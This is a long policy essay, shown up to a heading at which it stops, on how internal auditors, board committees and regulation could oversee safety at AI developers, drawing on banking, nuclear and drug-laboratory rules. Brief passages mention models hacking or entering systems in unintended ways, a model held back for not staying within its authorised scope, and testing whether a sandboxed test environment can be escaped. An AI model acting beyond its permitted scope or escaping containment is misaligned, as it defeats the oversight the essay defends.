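Directors turn to auditors for reassurance as well as facts. In *Internal audit*, Sarens, De Beelde and Everaert (2009) studied four Belgian companies and found that audit committees felt considerable discomfort about internal controls and the wider control environment, and looked to internal auditors for comfort. The auditors could provide it because they knew the company, were close to people throughout it, and had the personal skills to explain what they saw. Both informal contact and formal reports and presentations gave comfort.

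This helps explain why directors value internal audit, but four case studies can't show whether their comfort was justified. Wells Fargo's directors also felt comfortable, and they were wrong to. The Belgian committees also took comfort from auditors' help in improving controls, which creates a conflict if the same auditors later assess those improvements. The committees were more comfortable overall when internal and external auditors worked together. An AI developer could copy this by having its internal auditors and the outside reviewers of its risk reports examine the same safeguard, but directors should hear where the two disagreed.

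A director who doesn't understand capability tests will find it hard to tell whether an audit's reassurances are justified. A law-firm article on Mondaq, written for companies that use AI, suggests making AI experience a criterion for at least one director on the audit, risk or governance committee. At an AI developer, though, relying on one expert is risky because colleagues may defer to her on all technical questions. If she misses a meeting or is an old friend of the head of research, nobody else will challenge him. The committee could reduce this dependence by paying a technical adviser who does no other work for the company.

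Expert directors also need time to consider the audits. Six three-hour meetings a year give them 18 hours. If they spent half of that on the 15 audits that the illustrative ten-person team can complete, each audit would get 36 minutes, including the private session. A separate safety committee helps because it doesn't also have to cover tax and accounting.

Directors' other roles have mixed effects on their oversight. A chief executive of another large company, such as Vas Narasimhan on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, may know how to question a confident manager but has a demanding job of his own. A director who sat on both the audit and safety committees of the same board could notice if executives told investors that a risk was under control but told safety staff that it wasn't. The overlap between OpenAI's nonprofit and commercial boards is more troublesome because it creates a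 conflict of interest.

### Whether a powerful chief executive cancels the benefit

Even an independent and expert audit committee may achieve little against a dominant chief executive. Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, tested this by combining ten characteristics of chief executives into an index of power. They judged audit committees by how often their companies had weaknesses in internal control. Every committee in the sample was fully independent, so the researchers compared them by financial expertise.

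Companies whose committees had more expertise had fewer weaknesses when the chief executive had little power. This link steadily weakened as the chief executive's power increased, and disappeared when that power was high enough. The pattern was stronger where chief executives profited more from insider trading. Lisic and colleagues conclude that a committee can look effective on paper without being effective in practice.

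Researchers can count only the weaknesses that somebody has found. If powerful chief executives hid weaknesses, companies with expert and inexpert committees would both appear to have few, and the difference between them would shrink for that reason alone. The committee would be failing in that case too, because it wouldn't know what was wrong. An audit function that reports directly to the committee is meant to prevent this.

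Chief executives may also influence who joins the committee. Lisic and colleagues found that this didn't explain their results, but Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, found evidence of it in 21,039 annual observations of US companies from 2006 to 2017. For an average company, the probability of appointing an accounting expert to the audit committee was about 13% at the 25th percentile of chief-executive power and 10% at the 75th, a 23% drop. The accounting experts on audit committees at companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to be experienced, of high status and socially independent of the chief executive.

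Bedford and colleagues found no sign that good experts avoid such companies. The experts weren't more likely to leave, and they didn't demand higher pay. The chief executive's social ties to the nominating committee mattered a great deal. US rules keep chief executives off that committee, but its members can still be the chief executive's former colleagues or classmates.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI developers led by their founders. At Anthropic, president Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee and is the chief executive's sister, a closer tie than most of those in the study. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic spreads founder power over seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei therefore has less formal power than a founder who owns most of the votes, though the other founders,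 who have worked with him for years, may rarely outvote him.

The studies also measured accounting expertise and accounting outcomes. Expertise in AI safety is not yet a recognised skill with agreed standards, as accounting is. A dominant founder can probably weaken a safety committee in the same way, by withholding information or favouring agreeable members, but the size of the effect at AI developers is unknown.

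A powerful chief executive can also improve safety. *The Role of CEO Power and Audit Committees in Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) found that companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to manage cybersecurity risk, and that effective audit committees exercised more oversight of it. A founder who takes a risk seriously can get a reluctant company to spend money on reducing it. But an audit committee is most useful when the founder disagrees with it, and in those cases the founder's power is an obstacle.

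### OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned to the job four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The public evidence about what Altman had failed to tell the board is weak. Schuett's second-hand account relies on a 2023 article by the journalist Charles Duhigg, which reported that board members felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

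These accounts can both be true, because directors who believe that someone has misled them will stop trusting him, whether or not the subject was safety. The review's conclusion explains why the board acted, but it leaves open whether each of the directors' complaints was accurate. Even accurate complaints wouldn't show that the missing information was about risk controls.

For this reason, nobody can say what an internal audit function would have changed. If Altman had described a safety process to the board, an auditor could have checked whether it existed, but could have done much less to settle a dispute over what he said in a private conversation. The auditor's evidence might have strengthened the directors' case, or cleared Altman and saved them from a mistake. Even if the evidence had proved the directors right, the employees might still have threatened to leave.

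The crisis does show that a legal power can fail in practice. The directors were entitled to dismiss the chief executive, but they needed employees and investors to accept the decision, and neither did. Dismissal is also a drastic response to a dispute about information. A board with its own auditors could have started with smaller steps, such as demanding records, ordering a second test or delaying a launch, which would have given employees less reason to revolt.

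OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework shortly after the crisis. According to Schuett, it required the board to be involved in certain decisions and allowed the board to overrule senior management. That gave the new directors a less drastic option than firing the CEO, which their predecessors had done.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to oversee the company's main risks. This duty dates from the 1996 Caremark case. Stockholders can hold directors liable if they utterly failed to set up a system for reporting to the board, or had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Stockholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they used poor judgement, and bad faith is very hard to prove.

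In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a stockholder's suit on behalf of the ice cream maker Blue Bell against its directors. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's products had killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold and came close to bankruptcy.

The stockholder's complaint described a board with no regular way of hearing about food safety. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* lists two of the alleged gaps: no committee was responsible for food safety, and the full board didn't regularly set aside meeting time for it. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. The stockholder said the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them.

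A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it (Dechert, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim*, 2019). Blue Bell made only ice cream, so its survival depended on customers believing it was safe. If managers had ten warnings and the directors had none, the company lacked a channel for getting warnings to the board. An internal auditor who reported to the board could have provided one if food safety was in her audit plan.

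The Boeing decision of September 2021 examined more closely what directors do after a warning. Stockholders had sued over the two 737 MAX crashes. The D&O Diary (2021) reports that the court found sufficient allegations that the board had set up no way to oversee safety before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, and that it then ignored warning signs until the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the court allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed but dismissed those against the officers.

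The court also thought it reasonable to assume that if the documents Boeing had handed over contained nothing in the directors' favour on some point, no such evidence existed. At this stage of the case, a director who had questioned managers closely about safety could therefore appear not to have done so if the minutes didn't record it. Weil (2021) treats the decision as a reminder that boards must oversee "mission critical" safety risks.

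Both rulings came before any trial and addressed whether the stockholders' detailed allegations, if true, would support a claim. No court had yet found that the directors broke the law. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the case as one of a series in which the Delaware Court of Chancery let claims against independent directors proceed after a disaster. Such claims are still difficult to win, although they have become easier to start.

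A Delaware court could well treat model safety as critical to a company that sells little except AI models, as one treated food safety at Blue Bell. But neither ruling concerned AI, and the argument is weaker for a company like Alphabet, which has many other businesses. According to the article on Mondaq, fragmented regulation also leaves directors without a clear minimum standard for overseeing AI.

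The duty gives directors a good reason to put safety on the agenda and keep proper minutes, but it doesn't ensure that the information they receive is good. A board that receives a shallow audit every quarter has a reporting system and may be safe from this kind of claim. Once an auditor warns directors in writing that staff aren't reading alerts, the directors take a legal risk if they do nothing, which gives company lawyers another reason to want a vaguer report. But a thin record can also count against directors, as the Boeing case shows. They protect themselves better by recording the warning and what they did about it.

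### Who has actually delayed releases

AI developers have delayed models and training several times, but public accounts mostly attribute these decisions to management. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar". In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she describes a trade-off between keeping the model within its authorised scope and preventing it from giving up too easily.

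Neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The table compares this decision with others by what is publicly known of the board's role:

| Decision | Who explained it publicly | The board's known role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses its chief executive, November 2023 | The board | The directors decided, and he returned four days later. |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, September 2026 | The company | None in the accounts by Beaumont and CBS News |
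| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The head of safety systems | None in the accounts by Beaumont and CBS News |
| Anthropic postpones training its next frontier model by at least six weeks | The chief executive, who called it proactive | Not established |

Only one decision in the table clearly came from a board. It was about a person, and it didn't last. The table contains no documented case of a board committee delaying a release or ordering a repair. Such cases may have gone unreported, because committees work in private and a company has little reason to announce that its directors overruled its executives. Repairs are even less visible than delays. If a committee ordered a developer to hire more people to review alerts, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

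A committee's power to stop a release can also influence executives when the committee doesn't use it. OpenAI's executives may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because they expected the committee to stop it, but they could have made the same decision if the committee had never looked at the model. The delay is good evidence that researchers could raise a concern and that management would act on it even if that meant delaying a release, but it isn't evidence either way about the committee's influence.

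Developers could make it easier for outsiders to judge how boards act on audit findings, without revealing technical secrets. Each year, a board committee could publish how many launches it examined, how many it delayed or allowed only on conditions, and how many high-rated audit findings were still open after their deadline. If a committee had reviewed 12 launches and imposed conditions on none, it might have excellent managers or poor information, and outsiders would know to ask which.

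### The case for and against trusts and nonprofit control

Most directors answer to investors, who lose money when a launch is delayed. The argument for Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit is that they free directors from some of this pressure. A director elected by Anthropic's trust can support an auditor who wants to postpone a model's launch without fearing that stockholders will vote her out, and the trustees who could replace her have no financial stake in the launch.

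Events at OpenAI in 2023 offer some support for this. Directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive without the investors' consent, even though the company was extremely successful. Whether or not they were right, fear of the shareholders didn't stop them. A board of investors' representatives would probably have been slower to try.

Those events are also the best evidence for the other side, because the investors and employees got what they wanted within four days. The nonprofit had legal control, but it couldn't control people who were free to leave or the money the company needed. Anthropic's trust has never faced such a public test. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public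 Benefit Trust*.

Critics also doubt that the trust is as strong as its four of seven board seats suggest. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but object that its governing agreement isn't public, that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders can override it in ways few people understand. As members of the Oversight Board, they have an interest in promoting a different model, and they wrote in July 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus. But their objection about shareholders is consistent with Mowshowitz's later reading of the prospectus.

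Head Topics, a news aggregator and so a weaker source than the prospectus, reports a further limit. The trust nominates the seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, but appointing or removing that director reportedly requires consent from the nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If this is accurate, the trust can fill three seats freely but needs the founders' cooperation for the fourth, so an auditor counting on four independent votes to keep her job might have only three.

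Trusts and nonprofits also add a layer between the people with power and the people with information. If an engineer knows that the alerts went unread, the auditor may find out and tell the directors, who may then tell the trustees. Part-time trustees who never meet an auditor depend on directors for information about the company, much as directors depend on executives.

These arrangements probably make it easier for directors to accept a delay, but they do much less to help them recognize when one is necessary. Anthropic's trust could use its existing power over board seats to address this gap. Before re-electing a member of the safety and risk committee, the trustees could ask which serious findings the committee received that year, what it ordered in response and which fixes are overdue. A director who expected those questions would have a reason to ask the executives first.

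## Independence rules in other high-risk industries and for AI

AI developers mostly decide whether to have auditors, what auditors may see and who receives their findings. Regulators in banking, nuclear power and drug testing leave companies less choice. But these regulators define independence differently. A company can also set up every office the rules require and still miss a serious fault.

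### Banks, nuclear plants and drug laboratories

Banking rules come closest to internal audit as the IIA defines it. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, set out 20 principles in *The internal audit function in banks* (2012). Under these principles, every bank should have a permanent audit function that covers all its activities, including outsourced ones. Auditors should have unconditional access to records, data, premises and the minutes of decision-making bodies. Directors who approve the audit plan are also taken to accept that the auditors need an adequate budget to carry it out. The committee warns against linking auditors' pay to the financial results of the business lines they audit, a problem similar to auditors owning company shares.

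The Basel principles have no legal force of their own, so national regulators have to apply them. In the United States, the OCC issued guidelines for large banks in 2014. Under these guidelines, the board's audit committee approves the chief audit executive's appointment, removal and pay, and no executive who runs a business line may oversee the audit function. Auditors must tell the committee about significant cases in which staff don't follow the bank's risk framework. If a bank doesn't meet the guidelines, the OCC may demand a plan to fix the problem and can issue an enforceable order if the bank doesn't carry out the plan.

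The OCC's guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt most of the banks now covered. Wells Fargo, whose auditors reassured its board for years, would still be covered.

The rule for US nuclear plants, Appendix B to part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, dates from 1970. It requires the people who check quality to have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions work. They must also be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. Auditors can't have direct responsibility for the area they audit. But the rule doesn't mention a board of directors, and the managers in charge of the audited area review the results.

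Section 58.35 of the US drug regulations requires laboratories that test drug safety on animals or in glassware, before trials on people, to have a quality assurance unit. The unit's members must be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct the study they are checking. They inspect the work while it is under way, then check that the final report matches the raw data. They must immediately tell the study director and management about any problem they find that could affect the study's integrity.

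| | Large US banks | US nuclear plants | US drug-safety laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditors | The board's audit committee approves the choice of chief audit executive. | The plant operator's management | The laboratory's management |
| Who sets the budget | The board approves the plan, which under the Basel principles implies an adequate budget. | Management, though cost must not override safety | Management, which must provide the resources |
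| Guaranteed access | All records, data, premises and minutes, under the Basel principles | The levels of management that the checkers need to reach | A schedule of all studies and a copy of every study plan |
| Who reads the reports | The audit committee and government examiners | Managers of the audited area; government inspectors can ask for them | The study director and management |
| What can follow a breach | A corrective plan, then an enforceable order | Fines, orders or loss of the operating licence | The regulator can reject the study or disqualify the laboratory. |

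Only the banking rules have auditors report to the board instead of management. In the other two industries, reviewers must be separate from the people whose work they check, but the head of quality can report to the same chief executive as those people. An AI developer could meet that weaker standard by moving its model evaluators out of the research division. This would improve its second line of defence, but the directors would still depend on executives for information.

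The weaker standard may be enough in a drug laboratory because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on the results when it decides whether a company can sell a new drug. The FDA can disregard a study if the laboratory broke the rules, and a company may have to repeat a two-year animal study if its records are unreliable. Managers therefore have a commercial reason to want the quality unit to catch mistakes early. An AI developer normally needs no approval to release a model in the United States, so it loses much less from a badly run capability test.

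AI developers could easily copy two features of the laboratory rule. The quality unit keeps a master schedule of every study, which makes an embarrassing study harder to hide. A developer's auditors could keep a similar register of every model in training or internal use, with the tests planned for each. The unit also signs a statement, attached to the final report, that lists when it inspected the study and when it reported its findings. If each of Anthropic's Risk Reports carried such a statement, readers would know which safeguards someone had inspected.

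The FDA normally doesn't ask to see what the unit found in those inspections. It reasons that staff will write more candidly if the agency won't use their words against the laboratory. But this means the FDA could miss a pattern of warnings that management ignored.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that FirstEnergy then operated. The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. The workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water, and it wasn't designed to do that alone.

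There had been signs of trouble at the plant for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and by 2001 staff were changing some filters every few days instead of about once a month. They also had to keep cleaning deposits off the building's air coolers. Engineers had proposed cutting openings in the structure above the lid so workers could inspect and clean the lid properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the job.

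FirstEnergy had the quality assurance staff that Appendix B required. After a refuelling shutdown in 2000, its auditors praised the plant's engineers for their persistence in cleaning boric acid off the reactor lid. But workers had left some of the acid in place, and it hid the corrosion underneath. The auditors had the authority to object, but they accepted the engineers' account of the job. Of the four steps from a fault to a decision, they examined the right area but failed to detect the fault.

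The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also missed it. Its inspectors at the plant knew about some of the symptoms but didn't connect them. In August 2001, after nozzles had cracked at other reactors, the NRC asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a desire to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision.

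The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, and the following year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over misleading statements to the regulator.

Appendix B may still be useful, since nobody knows how many faults it helped quality staff at other plants catch. But the case shows that a rule can give an auditor the right to object without ensuring that she sees evidence of a problem. A photograph of the lid would have helped FirstEnergy's auditors more than a further guarantee of organisational freedom. A safety auditor at an AI developer could make the same mistake if she accepts a research team's assurance that a test environment is sealed without testing whether she can get out of it.

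### What the European code requires

The closest thing to an internal audit rule for AI developers is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts including Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio. Under Commitment 8, developers that sign the code must decide who oversees the most serious risks from their models, who manages them, who monitors them and who gives the board assurance about this work. The last role corresponds to the third line in the Three Lines Model. The code mentions a chief audit executive and an internal audit function as ways to provide assurance, but it leaves the choice to the company, as Gomez and colleagues point out.

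The commitment also requires signatories to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would help an auditor who needs 600 runs of a test and gets 100 a week, but the code sets no minimum and lets each company decide what is enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, follows the code by including separate sections on responsibilities, resources and a healthy risk culture, but a developer could complete all three without creating an audit team.

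The code is also optional. It is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order a company to withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

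These penalties are much heavier than any in American AI laws. But a signatory could assign assurance to a small team that briefs a board committee once a year and whose head reports to the chief executive, and argue that this met Commitment 8. The Commission would then have to show that the arrangement was inadequate for the risks. An OCC examiner would have an easier task, because the bank guidelines specify who must approve the audit head's pay and removal.

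### State laws and stock-exchange rules

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance for implementing it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, both laws also require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. This does not oblige developers to hire any. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that neither state required independent audits.

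In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls for complying with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor could therefore ask whether anyone inside the company tests those controls, but the law does not appear to require an internal audit function.

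The law is fairly detailed on the auditor's independence and access:

- The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from her fee, and the fee can't depend on what she finds.
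- She is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that this includes unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary". The state agency and the attorney general can ask for the full text, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

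These conditions would rule out some obvious abuses, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Even if her fee doesn't depend on what she finds this year, her chance of being hired again next year can, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat. Illinois could reduce the pressure to please the developer by letting the state agency assign auditors from an approved list.

The scope of an audit matters as much as the choice of auditor. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the section on safety frameworks, followed by a report of findings and recommendations. If a developer commits to little in its framework, an auditor can truthfully report full compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) does require the framework to cover some relevant subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company.

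Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, tell employees each month what has happened to their reports, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. Directors could learn from the summary about a problem the auditor missed. Someone in management will probably write it, however, so an auditor should compare it with a sample of the original reports.

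Outsiders have few ways to enforce any of these laws. Wilson Sonsini finds that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation.

Stock-exchange rules do not require AI developers to audit the safety of their models. Since 2004, the New York Stock Exchange has required listed companies to have an internal audit function, though newly listed companies have a year to comply. The function must assess risk management as well as internal control, and a company may outsource it to a firm other than the one that audits its accounts. A company could meet this requirement with an audit team that had never examined an AI model. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are all listed on Nasdaq, which does not require an internal audit function.

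### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a statement with President Donald Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they agreed to four layers of checks:

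1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will "ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and that someone fixes any problems.
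3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

As written, this exceeds what any American law requires of AI developers. It combines an internal team, an outside assessment and a board committee, and it refers to "internal" auditors who report to that committee. If all six signatories carry it out well, each will have something like the third line that Schuett could not find in 2024.

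The second layer could also be much weaker, because the accord doesn't require the internal team to be independent of management and makes it responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. Team members who decide how to repair a monitoring system will later be judging their own repair. A developer could also give the job to its existing safety staff under a new name. To prevent this, the board committee could appoint the team's head, approve its budget and leave repairs to the people who own the controls.

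Trump's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

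This schedule leaves enough time to create the offices but not to test much. An audit team formed on the last day of December would have one month before the committee met. A thorough audit takes longer than that, so directors in January could review plans and appointments but would have few findings. Another problem is that the auditors may start before the minimum standards exist. A deadline for each committee to receive its first complete audit would be more informative.

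#### Objections to a voluntary accord

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

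Duball also describes a New York Times report published the day of the signing. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the tests went ahead without proper security checks despite staff concerns. If that account is right, people inside the company saw the danger in time but had no one outside the chain of command who could take their concerns to the directors. A voluntary accord provides such a person only if the company wants one.

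There is a reasonable case for starting with a nonbinding accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. National Law Review suggests that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete and that outside assessment might adapt more easily. Congress had also failed to agree on a law, so a binding alternative wasn't available that month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and its text allows the steps to be made law later. But a company that finds the checks expensive can let them lapse in the meantime, whereas an OCC examiner can return every year to see whether a bank's audit function still works.

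Even so, public promises may have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can already punish companies that make deceptive claims to consumers. To use that power here, it would need evidence that a company had misled people, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. Trump left the commission out when he named agencies that could deal with problems.

#### Who counts as independent

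Auditors raise a different objection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

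She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and a separate review of the assessors' quality. She also wants reports to state what the assessors left out. She thinks good assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, because neither group is qualified to judge everything. One model for this is a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC, which combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

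Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so tighter qualifications could bring it business and exclude competitors. The same caution applies to Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose author wants rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. But the price pressure they fear is real. Suppose a thorough assessment of a model's safeguards costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $400,000. If both satisfy the accord, a developer that hires the careful firm pays five times as much for a report that is more likely to embarrass it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so nothing in the accord prevents a developer from choosing the cheaper firm.

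High entry requirements are also risky because few people can evaluate frontier models, and some of the best of them work at small research organisations with no accreditation. A rule written around large audit firms could exclude METR while admitting a company that had never tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The board committee could avoid this by hiring two organisations for one assessment, provided one of them took responsibility for the conclusion.

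### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Outsiders can also check the internal auditors. The IIA requires a qualified external assessor to review every internal audit function at least once every five years. The assessor reads old working papers, interviews directors and managers, and judges whether the auditors followed professional standards. At an AI developer, the audit team and most of what it audits may change twice in that time, so a yearly review of a few audits would be more useful than a complete review every five years.

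The reviewer could learn more by repeating part of the work. Suppose the internal auditors find 30 serious faults in a developer's monitoring systems. An outside team examines the same systems without seeing the auditors' results and finds 20, including 12 that the auditors also found. The outside team therefore found 40% of the auditors' 30. If it also found about 40% of all the faults, the total is around 50 (20 ÷ 0.4). The two teams together found 38 different faults, so roughly 12 remain undiscovered.

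Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the two teams search independently and one fault is about as easy to find as another. If both teams start from a list of systems that management drew up, they will miss everything that isn't on it, and the estimate will be too low. Still, directors would get a number they could not get from the internal auditors alone, and a large gap between the two teams' lists of faults would give them something specific to ask about.

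Outside evaluators embedded in the company could check things that don't appear in working papers. They could sit in on the meeting where a manager argues for a lower severity rating, or notice that the auditors never visit a particular team. Anthropic's yearly review of procedural compliance would not reveal either problem. A yearly reviewer can confirm that the internal auditors issued a report on time, but an embedded evaluator may also know why the report changed from one month to the next.

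But outsiders depend on the developer too. It usually pays them, decides what they may see and can decline to renew their contract. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one client can do an evaluation firm serious harm. A firm that earns half its income from one developer might have to dismiss staff if it lost that client, whereas a large accounting firm with 500 similar-sized clients would lose only 0.2% of its income. Evaluators who take no fee may still need early access to models for their research. They may also hope to work for the developer later, or come to like its staff.

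Industry funding doesn't have to cause this problem. Fees from banks fund the OCC, and nuclear operators pay most of the NRC's costs, but the banks and operators can't choose a more agreeable inspector or stop paying their current one. AI developers could contribute to a common fund in proportion to their computing power, and a body they don't control could assign evaluators and rotate them every two or three years. The evaluators would also need the right to report directly to the board committee, and the developer should have to tell the committee whenever it refuses them access. If the developer ends an evaluator's contract early, the directors should hear the reason from both the developer and the evaluator.

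The internal auditors can in turn help check the work of outside evaluators, because they know which systems the developer left out of an evaluator's contract and can tell the directors. This works best if neither group influences the other's budget, since groups that need each other's goodwill may end up praising each other.

### The rules side by side

The table covers the main rules and commitments. "Outside audit" here means an audit of safety or risk controls, not a financial audit.

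| Rule or commitment | Internal function | Outside audit | From when | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC guidelines for large banks | Required, under the board's audit committee | Not required; government examiners inspect | 2014 | The OCC may require a plan and then issue an order. |
| US nuclear rule, Appendix B | Quality assurance required, but not a line to the board | Not required; government inspectors work on site | 1970 | Fines, orders or loss of the licence |
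| US drug-laboratory rule | A quality assurance unit required, reporting to management | Not required; the FDA inspects | 1979 | The FDA can reject the study. |
| New York Stock Exchange | Required, but need not cover AI safety | Not required | 2004 | The exchange can ultimately delist the company. |
| Nasdaq | Not required | Not required | – | – |
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Someone must give assurance; internal audit is one option | Where appropriate | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Fines under the AI Act |
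| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required | January 2026 | The attorney general can seek penalties. |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | January 2027 | The attorney general can seek penalties. |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Not required | Required every year | January 2028 | State enforcement; no private lawsuits |
| White House accord | An internal team, not necessarily independent | Promised, with no definition of independence | Team and auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No penalty |

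Illinois requires an outside audit but not an internal audit function, while the EU code emphasises internal assurance and makes the need for an outside audit depend on the circumstances. A developer subject to both could reasonably build one internal audit team for the two regimes and have the Illinois auditor check its work. Treating the Illinois audit as a substitute for that team would be less sensible, because an annual audit can't keep up with a company that releases several models between audits.

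### What AI still lacks

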